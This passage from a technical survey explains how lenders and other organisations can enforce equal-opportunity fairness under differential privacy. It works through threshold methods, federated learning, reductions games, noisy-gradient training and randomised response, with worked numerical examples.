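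The measured gap also contains sampling error, because the lender wants equal true positive rates among future applicants, and rates measured on 800 and 200 qualified people differ from the population's rates by chance. The standard deviation of this error is 3.7 points, more than three times that of the privacy noise at $\epsilon = 1$. The two are equal at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.28, and at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the privacy noise is about 11 points. Privacy noise in a rate is inversely proportional to the number of people, whereas sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so for a large lender sampling error dominates even at quite strict privacy levels.

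### Group-specific thresholds

A lottery is a crude way to correct a classifier because it cannot favor the applicants who would repay. Only a third of the 240 refused applicants in group 1 would repay, and the linear program cannot distinguish them from the rest using the yes-or-no decision alone. Most classifiers first produce a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment. A lender that keeps the scores can lower the threshold for group 1 and approve the refused applicants with the highest scores.

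These thresholds are the best possible correction when the lender knows the true probabilities and may use the group attribute. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites a proof that the best rule with equal true positive rates always uses group-specific thresholds. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) also uses them for its group-aware classifiers. A private version of this correction has to estimate both the scores and the thresholds without revealing too much about anyone.

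Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, do this for demographic parity, as Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, had done by a different method. The guarantee of Xue and Yu is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy for the whole record, including features and label. Let $\eta_a(x)$ be the probability that a member of group $a$ with features $x$ would repay, and $\pi_a$ the group's share of the population. The most accurate rule under their constraint approves an applicant if

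$$\eta_a(x) \ge \frac12 + \frac{\tau(2a-1)}{2\pi_a}.$$

A single number, $\tau$, moves both thresholds. In the running example, group 0 makes up 75% of the 1,600 applicants and group 1 makes up 25%. At $\tau = -0.05$, the threshold is about 0.53 for group 0 and 0.40 for group 1, so it moves further in the smaller group.

The central algorithm, CDP-Fair, splits the data in half. It uses one half to estimate the group shares, adding Gaussian noise to them. It also estimates the repayment probabilities from that half by averaging the labels of people with similar features. These probabilities form a curve, so the algorithm adds a random smooth curve to them. It uses the other half to compute the difference in approval rates for every possible $\tau$. This difference never rises as $\tau$ grows. The algorithm then shifts all the differences up or down by the same random amount and picks the $\tau$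 closest to zero at which the shifted difference is within the tolerance.

One random number is enough for the second half because changing one record moves the curve only slightly at any $\tau$. Xue and Yu prove that the chosen $\tau$ is then private too. If the lender has 10,000 records, a fifth of them in the smaller group, and uses $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, the random shift has a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points.

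The difference in approval rates among new applicants exceeds the tolerance by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{N\epsilon},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of records. The first term is sampling error and the second is privacy noise, as in the running example. Unlike Theorem 3.1, this result covers new applicants directly, but it gives only a rate of decline, so a lender cannot read a percentage off it. It also assumes that neither group is vanishingly small and that the repayment probabilities vary smoothly with the features.

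### Data on several servers

The federated algorithm, FDP-Fair, is for organisations such as hospitals that hold separate data sets and cannot pool them. Each organisation's server sends only noisy summaries to a central server, in two steps. It first sends noisy estimates of the group shares and repayment probabilities, computed from half of its data. The central server combines these estimates, and each organisation's server uses the result to score the people in the other half of its data. No party has the exact combined curve of the difference in approval rates, so none can shift it by a single random amount as CDP-Fair does.

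Each server instead counts how many people's scores fall into each of many narrow bins, and arranges the counts in a binary tree. The lowest level holds the bin counts, and each higher level holds the totals of neighbouring pairs from the level below. The server adds Gaussian noise to every count. The number of people above any threshold is then estimated by adding at most one noisy count per level, which for 1,024 bins means at most ten counts instead of several hundred. Each person also affects only one count per level, so the privacy loss grows with the number of levels, not the number of bins. The central server averages the trees, giving more weight to servers with more data or weaker privacy requirements. It then corrects places where noise has made the difference in approval rates rise with $\tau$, and selects a threshold.

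Xue and Yu split the upper bound on the excess risk into four parts. Excess risk here is a measure of how far the classifier's decisions fall short of those of the best fair classifier. They do not use the plain difference in error because it can be negative, as it was when the extra tolerance made the private classifier less fair but more accurate. Write $S$ for the number of servers, $N$ for the records on each, $d$ for the number of features and $s$ for the smoothness of the repayment probabilities. A further number, $\mu$, is larger when fewer people are close to the threshold. The parts are then of the following order:

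| Source of the loss | Order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Classification itself | $(SN)^{-s(1+\mu)/(2s+d)}$ |
| Privacy in classification | $(SN^2\epsilon^2)^{-s(1+\mu)/(2s+2d)}$ |
| Fairness without privacy | $(SN)^{-(1+\mu)/(2\mu)}$ |
| Privacy in the fairness step | $(SN^2\epsilon^2)^{-(1+\mu)/(2\mu)}$ |

The two fairness parts disappear if the most accurate classifier already meets the constraint. Otherwise they can still be small, because they do not depend on the number of features. With one server, 10,000 records, three features, $\epsilon = 1$ and $s = \mu = 1$, the four parts are of order 0.025, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.00000001, ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning a private curve in several dimensions is much harder than finding one private threshold. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second part rises to about 0.03 and becomes the largest, while the fourth rises to about 0.000001.

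Most of the privacy penalty in this example comes from protecting the data used to learn the scores. Jagielski and colleagues avoid that penalty by leaving features and labels unprotected. In the formulas, dividing the same 10,000 records among five servers enlarges both privacy parts, because $SN^2$ falls from 100 million to 20 million while $SN$ stays the same.

Xue and Yu prove these results only for demographic parity, though they remark that minor modifications would extend the algorithm to other measures, including equal opportunity. For equal opportunity, the calibration step would compare approval rates among qualified people, so its noise would presumably depend on the number of qualified people in the smaller group. In the running example, that number is 200 instead of 400, which would double the noise in the threshold step.

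### When the lender cannot ask for the attribute

The linear program and the algorithms of Xue and Yu need the applicant's group at the moment of decision, which is a serious drawback. A lender that is not allowed to ask about race cannot use them. Even where the law allows asking, Jagielski and colleagues point out that treating people differently by group can count as disparate treatment. If only a regulator holds the attribute, the lender and regulator might train a model once by secure computation, but they could hardly run such a computation for every application. Differential privacy protects the people in the training data, but a new applicant still has to disclose a group to get a decision.

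Equalizing true positive rates without using the group attribute can greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the earlier lender's credit score predicts repayment better in group 0 than in group 1, and the groups are equally large. Approving only the high scorers gives 70% accuracy and true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.60. A group-aware lender can close this gap by also approving half of the low scorers in group 1, which lowers accuracy to 67.5%. A group-blind lender that approves high scorers with probability $p$ and low scorers with probability $q$ has a gap of $0.2\,|p - q|$. To close it, the lender must set $p = q$ and ignore the score, which lowers accuracy to 50%.

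The outcome is usually less extreme when there are many features, because some of them indicate the group. The DP Plug-in algorithm of Khurana and colleagues exploits this, and it needs no group attribute when it decides. It starts from a formula by Menon and Williamson for the best group-blind classifier under approximate equal opportunity. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an applicant with features $x$ would repay, $g(x)$ the probability that a qualified applicant with those features belongs to the favoured group (group 0 in the running example), and $\pi$ the share of applicants who are qualified. The classifier approves if

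$$\eta(x)\left\{1 - \frac{\lambda}{\pi}\big(g(x) - \bar c\big)\right\} > c.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of fairness against accuracy, while $c$ and $\bar c$ set the relative weight of different mistakes. With $\pi = 0.625$, $\lambda = 0.25$ and $c = \bar c = 0.5$, an applicant with $g(x) = 0.9$, who very probably belongs to group 0, needs a repayment probability of about 0.60, while one with $g(x) = 0.2$ needs only 0.45. If the lender could see the groups, the thresholds would be 0.625 for group 0 and 0.417 for group 1. The group-blind rule uses the features to set a threshold between these two.

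Only the estimate of $g$ requires the protected attribute, so only that estimate needs noise. Khurana and colleagues fit a regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights, and then add a random vector to the weights. Because of the penalty, one person's record can move the weights by at most $2/(m\Lambda)$, where $m$ is the number of records and $\Lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The random vector's average length is $2w/(m\Lambda\epsilon)$ for a model with $w$ weights. With 10,000 records, 20 weights, $\Lambda = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the average length is 0.4. Noise of this size changes $g(x)$ by at most about 0.1, and in the example just given it moves an applicant's threshold by at most about 0.03. With 2,000 records the noise is five times larger. A stronger penalty reduces the noise but makes the estimate of $g$ cruder.

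The guarantee is again attribute-only privacy at level $\epsilon$. Khurana and colleagues also describe the entire procedure as differentially private, but the estimate of $\eta$ uses features and labels without noise, so this stronger claim does not hold in general.

The accuracy and fairness result is weaker than Theorem 3.1 in that it limits only the regret, meaning the shortfall from the best achievable value of an objective that adds accuracy and fairness together. With enough records, the regret is small with high probability. The number required is the largest of the numbers needed to learn $\eta$, to learn $g$, and to make the random vector short enough. A smaller $\epsilon$ raises the last of these. The proof assumes that the true $g$ belongs to the family of models the lender fits. The rate at which regret declines depends on how many applicants lie close to the boundary between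 approval and refusal.

A small regret does not by itself limit the true positive rate gap. A lender who wants a gap of at most 0.02 must find the $\lambda$ that produces it. Trying many values of $\lambda$ uses no extra privacy budget, because the noisy model of $g$ stays the same, but measuring the resulting gap requires people whose true group the lender knows. In experiments by Khurana and colleagues, DP Plug-in beat the linear program in three of four comparisons. They measured the gap using the true attributes of the test set and did not count that as a privacy loss. A lender who tuned $\lambda$ this way would have to add noise to each measured gap and count the $\epsilon$ each measurement used.

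## Training under a fairness constraint with privacy noise

The DP Plug-in classifier does not need an applicant's group, but its guarantee does not directly limit the true positive rate gap. A lender that wants to limit the gap can impose the fairness constraint during training, searching a family of classifiers, such as all linear rules on a set of features, for the most accurate one that meets the constraint. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed how to do this with ordinary training software in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. (Alekh Agarwal, the first author, is not the Agarwal of the impossibility theorem.) Training requires the protected attribute, but the finished classifier can be group-blind.

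### The learner and the auditor

The method is a game between two programs. The learner picks classifiers, and the auditor sets a price on each way of violating the constraint. For equal opportunity with two groups there are two prices: $\lambda_0$ applies when group 0's true positive rate is too high, and $\lambda_1$ when group 1's is. The learner pays the auditor

$$L(Q,\lambda) = \mathrm{err}(Q) + \lambda_0(\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1 - \gamma) + \lambda_1(\mathrm{TPR}_1 - \mathrm{TPR}_0 - \gamma).$$

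$Q$ is a randomised classifier, which is a list of classifiers with a probability for each. The lender draws one classifier from $Q$ for every decision. The error $\mathrm{err}(Q)$ is the share of wrong decisions. The learner minimises the payoff and the auditor maximises it.

Once the multipliers $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are fixed, the learner trains a classifier as usual, except that some mistakes count more than others. In the running example, the qualified members of group 1 are an eighth of the 1,600 applicants and those of group 0 are half. If $\lambda_0 = \lambda$ and $\lambda_1 = 0$, refusing a qualified person counts as $1 + 8\lambda$ mistakes in group 1 and $1 - 2\lambda$ mistakes in group 0. At $\lambda = 0.1$, these weights are 1.8 and 0.8. Approving an unqualified person counts as one mistake in either group. Any training program that accepts weights can solve this problem,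 and because the group affects only the weights, the classifier doesn't need it as an input.

The auditor keeps a running score $\theta_k$ for each constraint $k$, starting at zero. In each round it sets the prices

$$\lambda_k = B\,\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{\theta_{j}}},$$

so the prices never add up to more than a chosen bound $B$. The learner responds with the best classifier at those prices. The auditor then measures how far that classifier violates each constraint and adds the result, times a small learning rate, to the scores. After $T$ rounds, the output is a randomised classifier that gives each of the $T$ classifiers the same probability.

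To see why the average matters, suppose the learner has only two rules: keep the base classifier's decisions, or also approve all 240 refused applicants in group 1, of whom 80 would repay. The second rule avoids 80 mistakes that count $1 + 8\lambda$ each and makes 160 new ones that count 1 each, so it is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.125. When $\lambda$ is below 0.125, the learner keeps the base classifier's decisions, group 0's true positive rate is 0.20 higher than group 1's, and the auditor raises $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 0.125, the learner uses the second rule, group 1's true positive rate is 1, which is 0.20 higher than group 0's, and $\lambda$ falls again. $\lambda$ settles around 0.125, and the learner uses each rule about half the time. On average, a refused applicant in group 1 is approved with probability one half, which is the same randomization that the linear program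 found.

After enough rounds the average play is close to an equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than some small $\nu$ by playing differently. Let $\hat Q$ be the average classifier, $Q^*$ the most accurate classifier that meets the constraint, and $v$ the amount by which the gap of $\hat Q$ exceeds $\gamma$. The auditor could have put its whole budget $B$ on that violation. The learner could have played $Q^*$, which owes nothing for violations. Since neither change gains more than $\nu$,

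$$\mathrm{err}(\hat Q) + Bv \le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu.$$

The excess error is therefore at most $2\nu$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the excess gap $v$ is at most $(1 + 2\nu)/B$. The 1 is usually far too pessimistic. In the two-rule example, the lender gains at most 2.5 points of accuracy from unfairness, so 0.025 could replace the 1.

Without privacy, computing time is the only obstacle to making both limits small. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows at most in proportion to $B^2/\nu^2$, so a developer can choose a large $B$ and run the game until $\nu$ is negligible. Sampling error still adds to the gap for new applicants, but the amount it adds shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people in the cell concerned, as long as the family of classifiers is not too flexible.

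A lender that objects to random decisions can use a variant without the auditor. This variant trains one classifier for each fairness penalty weight on a grid and keeps the classifier with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. For equal opportunity with two groups, the grid has only one dimension.

### Noise for both players

Both players use the protected attribute, the learner through its weights and the auditor through its measured violations. Jagielski and colleagues therefore add noise to both in their DP-oracle-learner algorithm.

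In each round, the learner picks its classifier with the exponential mechanism, which is more likely to select classifiers with a low payment. This random choice has to hide any one person's group. With $k$ groups and $n_{\min}$ people in the smallest cell, moving one person to another group changes the payment by at most $(2kB+1)/(n_{\min}-1)$. The auditor then measures the chosen classifier's violations and adds Laplace noise to each. Moving one person to another group changes the violations by at most $2k/(n_{\min}-1)$ in total.

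The game has $2T$ such noisy steps, and each receives the same privacy budget,

$$\epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon}{4\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

This division uses the sharper composition theorem, which requires a positive $\delta$. The whole algorithm is then $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private.

For group-blind classifiers, the privacy guarantee covers only the group attribute. A family of linear rules is infinite, but it can divide $m$ applicants into approved and refused in only about $m^d$ ways, where $d$ is the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility (for linear rules, the number of weights). The learner chooses among these divisions, and listing them requires everyone's exact features. Jagielski and colleagues state that the algorithm also protects the features if the lender instead fixes a finite list of classifiers in advance.

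Their Theorem 4.4 has the same form as the result without privacy. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$\mathrm{err}(\tilde Q) \le \mathrm{err}(Q^*) + 2\nu, \qquad |\mathrm{TPR}_a - \mathrm{TPR}_0| \le \gamma + \frac{1+2\nu}{B},$$

and the false positive rates obey the same limit as the true positive rates. The difference is that $\nu$ now has a floor:

$$\nu = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{B}{\min_{a,y}\hat q_{ay}}\sqrt{\frac{k\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\,\big(d\ln m + \ln(1/\beta)\big)}{m\,\epsilon}}\right),$$

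where $\tilde O$ hides constants and some logarithms. The benchmark $Q^*$ is the best fair classifier in the family. As with the linear program, a lender that wants only equal opportunity can delete the false positive constraints.

This learner needs much more data than the linear program. Halving the error limit takes four times as many records, compared with roughly twice as many for the linear program. The smallest cell now affects accuracy as well as fairness, because calculating the learner's weights involves dividing by the cell's share, so one person can change them a lot if the cell is small.

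The constants in the proof are so large that the guarantee can be useless even with 100,000 records. For a lender with that many records, 5,000 of them in the smallest cell, and linear rules with ten weights, setting $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-7}$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $B = 1$ means the algorithm runs for 27 rounds with a privacy budget of 0.012 for each noisy step. (With so few rounds, dividing $\epsilon$ equally among the 54 steps would allow 0.019.) The auditor's noise is tolerable, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in each round that averages out to about 2 points over all the rounds. But the learner's contribution to $\nu$ is about 20, which is useless as a bound on an error rate. Reducing $\nu$ to 0.1 would take roughly ten billion records, whereas Theorem 3.1 gave a usable guarantee for the linear program with 10,000.

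These are worst-case figures, and they assume an exponential mechanism that no one could run on that many possible divisions. In their experiments, Jagielski and colleagues replaced it with two linear regressions, one predicting the cost of approving an applicant and the other the cost of refusing, and the classifier makes the decision with the lower predicted cost. They added noise only to the products of features and costs, since the features alone do not contain the protected attribute. This version is still differentially private, but the accuracy and fairness theorem no longer applies, and on about 2,000 records even this version gave good results only at unreasonably large $\epsilon$.

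### Why the price bound becomes a real choice

In the private game, $\nu$ is roughly proportional to $B$. Higher prices magnify the effect of one person's group on the learner's payment, so the learner needs more noise. Suppose the data and privacy level are such that $\nu = 0.005B$:

| $B$ | Excess error at most | Gap beyond $\gamma$ at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
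| 20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Raising $B$ tightens the limit on the gap and loosens the limit on excess error, but no value of $B$ brings the gap limit below 0.01. Without privacy, the developer could keep $B = 50$ and run enough rounds to reduce $\nu$ to, say, 0.001. The excess error would then be at most 0.002, and the gap would exceed its target by at most about 0.02.

With differential privacy, adding rounds helps only up to a point, because each round uses part of a fixed privacy budget. The error from stopping the game early shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, but the noise in each round grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$. An intermediate number of rounds is therefore best, and going beyond it makes the guarantee worse. Jagielski and colleagues point out that this three-way conflict between privacy, fairness and accuracy does not arise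 when a lender wants only two of the three.

*The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) proposed another private reduction, which combines error and unfairness into a single objective with a heavy penalty on violations, then solves a series of weighted problems privately. It covers many fairness definitions. For equalized odds, it needs on the order of $k^4 d/(\epsilon\alpha^3)$ records to reduce both the excess error and the excess gap to $\alpha$. Alabi estimates that the game needs $k^3 d/(\epsilon\alpha^{3+r})$ records when the smallest cell's share is no more than $\alpha^{(1+r)/2}$. With two groups, a smallest cell of 5% and $\alpha = 0.05$, Alabi's method therefore needs a tenth as many records as the game, ignoring constants.

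The comparison is not settled, though. Alabi uses a smoothed version of equalized odds and different assumptions about the training software, and acknowledges that these make the comparison less direct. The analysis also assumes that the fairness measure is not too sensitive to changes in a group's average loss. True positive rates are more sensitive in smaller cells, so the size of the smallest cell may still matter through a hidden constant. On the other hand, the figure for the game appears to treat $B$ as fixed, but a gap limit of $\alpha$ requires $B$ to be at least $1/\alpha$, which would make the figure higher than Alabi assumes.

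### The extra cost of group-blind decisions

Jagielski and colleagues also give evidence that privacy is harder to combine with fairness when the classifier may not use the protected attribute. They study how much one record can change the lowest error rate achievable by a classifier whose false positive rates differ by at most $\gamma$ between groups. In their example with two group-blind rules, the largest change is at least of order $1/(\gamma m)$. When the family also includes the two rules that each approve exactly the members of one group, the largest change is at most of order $1/m$. At $\gamma = 0.02$, these bounds differ by a factor of about 50, ignoring constants.

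Their proof changes one person's feature, which attribute-only privacy does not protect, but a similar example works for equal opportunity when one person's group changes instead. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, with 500 qualified people in group 0 and 250 qualified and 250 unqualified people in group 1. A warning flag appears on the files of all the unqualified people, five of the qualified people in group 1 and one person in group 0. The lender may approve everyone, refuse only flagged applicants, or randomise between these two rules, as long as the equal-opportunity gap is at most 0.02.

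Refusing everyone with a flag makes six mistakes, and the gap in true positive rates is 0.998 − 0.980 = 0.018, which is within the limit of 0.02. If the one flagged person in group 0 is moved to group 1, the rates become 1 and 0.976, and the gap of 0.024 exceeds the limit. To reduce it to 0.02, the lender must approve everyone about 16% of the time, which raises the expected number of mistakes from 6 to 46. Changing one person's group therefore raises the lowest achievable error rate from 0.6% to 4.6%.

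A group-aware lender can close the excess gap with fewer added mistakes. It refuses flagged applicants as before, except that in about one decision in 260 it approves the applicant only if he or she belongs to group 1. Used for every decision, this second rule would make 749 mistakes, but used this rarely it adds fewer than three expected mistakes. It can be used so rarely because its true positive rates differ by 1 between the two groups, whereas approving everyone only dilutes the existing gap.

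To publish the best achievable error privately with the Laplace mechanism, a lender would have to add noise in proportion to this sensitivity, which means much more noise in the group-blind case. The jump comes from enforcing the tolerance exactly, and a lender willing to accept a gap of 0.024 would avoid it. The result does not prove that every private group-blind classifier must perform worse.

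The group-aware remedy needs less data to reach a given fairness gap, but it is also the clearest case of disparate treatment because it decides on group membership alone. Where the law forbids this, the lender has to use the group-blind version, with either a larger fairness gap or more data. This makes it harder to satisfy privacy law and anti-discrimination law together than to satisfy either alone.

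Group indicators also improve the guarantee for the game. When the family includes them, the learner can remove an excess gap of $v$ by mixing in indicators, which adds at most $(k-1)v$ to the error. If the auditor's penalty exceeds $k-1$ per unit of gap, it outweighs this added error. The fairness limit becomes $\gamma + 2\nu/(B-k+1)$, and setting $B = k$ reduces it to $\gamma + 2\nu$. This removes the $1/B$ term, so $B$ can stay small. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (2019) uses the same technique without privacy, with a penalty bound of 2 for two groups.

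Jagielski and colleagues prove the improved bound only for equal false positive rates. It does not extend to equalized odds in the same way, because an indicator raises a group's true and false positive rates together, while equalized odds may require raising one and lowering the other. For equal opportunity alone, the argument appears to work with true positive rates in place of false positive rates, but Jagielski and colleagues do not state that result.

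### Noisy gradients and a fairness penalty

The game requires a nearly optimal classifier in every round, computed from the full data set. This is unrealistic for a neural network, which developers train in many small steps, each based on a random sample of records called a mini-batch. At each step the program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the model's parameters the other way. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning* (Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta, 2022) adds fairness and privacy to this procedure. Its algorithm, DP-FERMI, minimises the usual training loss plus $\lambda$ times an unfairness penalty, where $\lambda$ is now a fixed weight that the developer chooses.

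The penalty measures how strongly decisions depend on the group. For equal opportunity it looks only at qualified people. If $p_{jr}$ is the share of them who receive decision $j$ and belong to group $r$, and $p_j$ and $p_r$ are the overall shares for that decision and that group, the penalty is

$$D = \sum_{j,r}\frac{p_{jr}^2}{p_j\,p_r} - 1.$$

It is zero exactly when the true positive rates are equal. Lowy and colleagues write out the versions for demographic parity and equalized odds, and note that the method also handles equal opportunity. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

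$$D = \frac{p_0\,p_1\,(\mathrm{TPR}_0 - \mathrm{TPR}_1)^2}{t(1-t)},$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are now the groups' shares of the qualified people and $t$ is the true positive rate for both groups together. In the running example the gap of 0.20 gives a penalty of 0.035. If group 1 had only 20 of the 1,000 qualified applicants instead of 200, the same gap would give about 0.005. The penalty therefore pays little attention to very small groups.

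The penalty squares the gap, so shrinking an already small gap lowers the penalty by almost nothing, and a finite $\lambda$ generally leaves some unfairness. Suppose the lender in the running example chooses what share of the refused applicants in group 1 to approve, and counts mistakes as its loss. The best choice leaves a gap of about 0.07 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.006 at $\lambda = 10$. The auditor's penalty, which is proportional to the gap itself, would close the gap entirely at a weight of 0.125.

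The formula for $D$ poses a problem for mini-batches, because a ratio computed from a small random sample is off on average, not just noisy. Lowy and colleagues avoid this with a rewriting that rests on a simple identity:

$$\frac{x^2}{p} = \max_w\,(2wx - w^2p).$$

The right side of the identity replaces the division of population shares with addition and subtraction, and each share is an average over people. Applying the identity to each combination of group and decision therefore turns the penalty into an average of one term per person, so a mini-batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. An auxiliary matrix $W$ holds the $w$ for each combination. Training becomes another two-player problem, which minimises the objective over the model's parameters and maximises it over $W$.

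At each step, DP-FERMI draws a mini-batch and moves the parameters down the gradient of the ordinary loss plus the penalty. Under attribute-only privacy, it adds Gaussian noise only to the penalty's gradient, because the ordinary loss depends only on features and labels. It then moves $W$ up its own noisy gradient and projects it back into a fixed region if it has left.

Let $n$ now be the number of records and $\rho$ the smallest group's share of them. The required standard deviation of the noise in each entry of $W$ is then

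$$\sigma_w = \frac{4\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\epsilon\, n\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The noise on the model's parameters follows the same formula, multiplied by bounds on how fast the model's output and $W$ can vary. The theorem also requires at least $(n\sqrt{\epsilon}/2b)^2$ steps for mini-batches of $b$ records. With $n = 10{,}000$ records, $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a smallest group of 20%, batches of 500 require at least 100 steps, each with a noise level of 0.03. Batches of 100 require at least 2,500 steps, and the noise level rises to 0.15.

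The privacy proof appears to omit a small effect. The algorithm uses the exact group shares, so moving one person to another group slightly changes those shares and therefore the gradient terms of everyone else in the two groups. The effect is minor when mini-batches are small compared with the data set. A developer could remove the doubt by releasing the group shares once with noise and using the noisy values.

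Lowy and colleagues prescribe more noise for full-record privacy because features and labels also need protection. But their proof bounds only one record's effect on the gradient of the penalty, and the record also affects the gradient of the ordinary loss. A more general theorem in the same paper covers the whole objective, with noise scaled to the full gradient. Developers who need full-record privacy should use the noise level from that theorem.

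### What convergence guarantees

According to Lowy and colleagues, DP-FERMI was the first private fair learning method with a proof of convergence that holds for mini-batches. If the loss and the model's output vary smoothly enough with the parameters, the expected squared length of the objective's gradient at the end is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\max(d_\theta,\,kl)\,\ln(1/\delta)}}{\epsilon\, n},$$

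where $d_\theta$ is the number of parameters and $l$ the number of possible labels. With 10,000 records, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is about 0.0015 for a logistic regression with 20 weights, ignoring constants. For a network with 1.6 million parameters, the size of the one they trained on face images, it is about 0.43. They used $\epsilon$ between 10 and 100 for that network.

A small gradient means that small changes to the parameters would hardly improve the objective, but it does not guarantee that the model is the best one available or that its true positive rate gap is below any stated level. Finding the best model is generally intractable for neural networks even without privacy, so a stronger theorem of this kind would be hard to prove. Still, a lender that must show a regulator a limit on the gap cannot get one from this result, whereas Theorem 4.4 at least has the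 form of such a limit.

As with DP Plug-in, the lender would have to measure the finished model's gap privately. Choosing $\lambda$ uses more of the privacy budget here, because trying ten weights means training on the data ten times, and each run uses part of the budget.

### Prices that change during training

Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck published a method in 2021 that falls between the game and DP-FERMI. It trains neural networks under fairness constraints with attribute-only privacy, using Lagrangian duality, the idea behind the auditor's penalty weights in the game. Training alternates between updating the model by gradient steps on the loss plus the weighted constraint violations, and raising the weight on any constraint the model still violates. The developer sets the constraints and the weights adjust during training, whereas DP-FERMI's fairness weight is fixed and the developer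 has to find a suitable value by trial.

DP-FERMI has the stronger theoretical support. Lowy and colleagues report that the Lagrangian dual method handles more than two classes and several fairness definitions, but has no proof of convergence or accuracy. The proof for the game does not cover this method, because it assumes that the learner finds a nearly optimal classifier in every round, which a few gradient steps on a neural network do not guarantee. DP-FERMI also gave the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy in Lowy and colleagues' experiments.

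In later work, Mozannar and colleagues run the learner and auditor game on attributes that people have already randomised, so the game itself needs no added noise. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game to more than two classes but does not include privacy. A modified version of Xue and Yu's threshold method may also work for equal opportunity under full-record privacy.

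*INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different imbalance in noisy-gradient training, which arises when people choose their own privacy levels. Patients with a stigmatised disease, for example, may ask for stronger protection than others. Their records then influence the model less, so it performs worse for similar patients even if they are as numerous in the data set as other patients. The algorithm gives less weight to the less important gradients in each batch, so that the model learns more from the people with stricter privacy. It does not constrain true positive rates, so a lender using it could still approve qualified applicants of one race more often than those of another.

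## Learning from attributes that people randomise themselves

Every method so far needs a party that holds the true attributes, whether the lender, a regulator or each hospital in a federation. Mozannar and colleagues drop that requirement by having each person randomise the protected attribute before reporting it. The lender receives the reported group $Z$ together with exact features and labels. Computing on the reports causes no further privacy loss, so the lender can train for as many rounds as it likes, but it must make decisions fair across groups it cannot observe.

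### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 as a survey technique for questions that people tend to evade. With $k$ groups, a person reports the true group with probability $\pi$ and each of the other groups with probability $\bar\pi$, where now

$$\pi = \frac{e^{\epsilon}}{k-1+e^{\epsilon}}, \qquad \bar\pi = \frac{1}{k-1+e^{\epsilon}}.$$

The ratio of the two probabilities is exactly $e^{\epsilon}$, so the mechanism uses the full privacy budget. At $\epsilon = 1$ with two groups, 73.1% of people report their true group. Each person can do this by telling the truth with probability 0.462 and otherwise reporting the result of a fair coin toss. With six groups and the same $\epsilon$, only 35% report their true group.

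Mozannar and colleagues chose this mechanism because it is optimal for estimating the distribution of groups under local privacy. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) instead looks for mechanisms that minimise unfairness in the data.

Suppose the 1,000 qualified applicants in the running example randomise their groups at $\epsilon = 1$. Of the 800 in group 0, about 215 report group 1, and of the 200 in group 1, about 54 report group 0. The lender expects to see this:

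| Reported group | Qualified | Approved | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 638.6 | 500.2 | 0.783 |
| 1 | 361.4 | 259.8 | 0.719 |

The gap between the reported groups is 0.064, although the true gap is 0.20, because each reported group contains people from both true groups. The mixing is worse for the smaller group. About 60% of people who report group 1 belong to group 0.

### Recovering the true gap

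The lender knows $\pi$, so it can undo the mixing. Let $n_0$ and $n_1$ be the true numbers of qualified people in the two groups and $N_0$ and $N_1$ the numbers who report them. On average,

$$N_0 = \pi n_0 + \bar\pi n_1, \qquad N_1 = \bar\pi n_0 + \pi n_1.$$

Solving these two equations for the true numbers gives

$$n_0 = \frac{\pi N_0 - \bar\pi N_1}{\pi - \bar\pi}, \qquad n_1 = \frac{\pi N_1 - \bar\pi N_0}{\pi - \bar\pi}.$$

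For the size of group 1 this is

$$n_1 \approx \frac{0.7311 \times 361.4 - 0.2689 \times 638.6}{0.4621} \approx 200.$$

The same formula works for the approved applicants, because approval does not depend on the coin toss:

$$\frac{0.7311 \times 259.8 - 0.2689 \times 500.2}{0.4621} \approx 120.$$

Group 1's true positive rate is therefore 120/200, or 0.60. For group 0, the same steps give 640 approvals among 800 people, or 0.80, so the gap is again 0.20.

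With more groups, the lender inverts a $k \times k$ matrix that has $\pi$ on the diagonal and $\bar\pi$ everywhere else. Each diagonal entry of the inverse is

$$C = \frac{k-2+e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon}-1},$$

and each of the other entries is $-1/(e^{\epsilon}-1)$. In the example, a person who reports group 1 counts as 1.58 people in group 1 and as −0.58 people in group 0. The weights add up to one person, but their size magnifies chance variation in the reports. For small $\epsilon$, $C$ is roughly proportional to $1/\epsilon$.

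### The cost in precision

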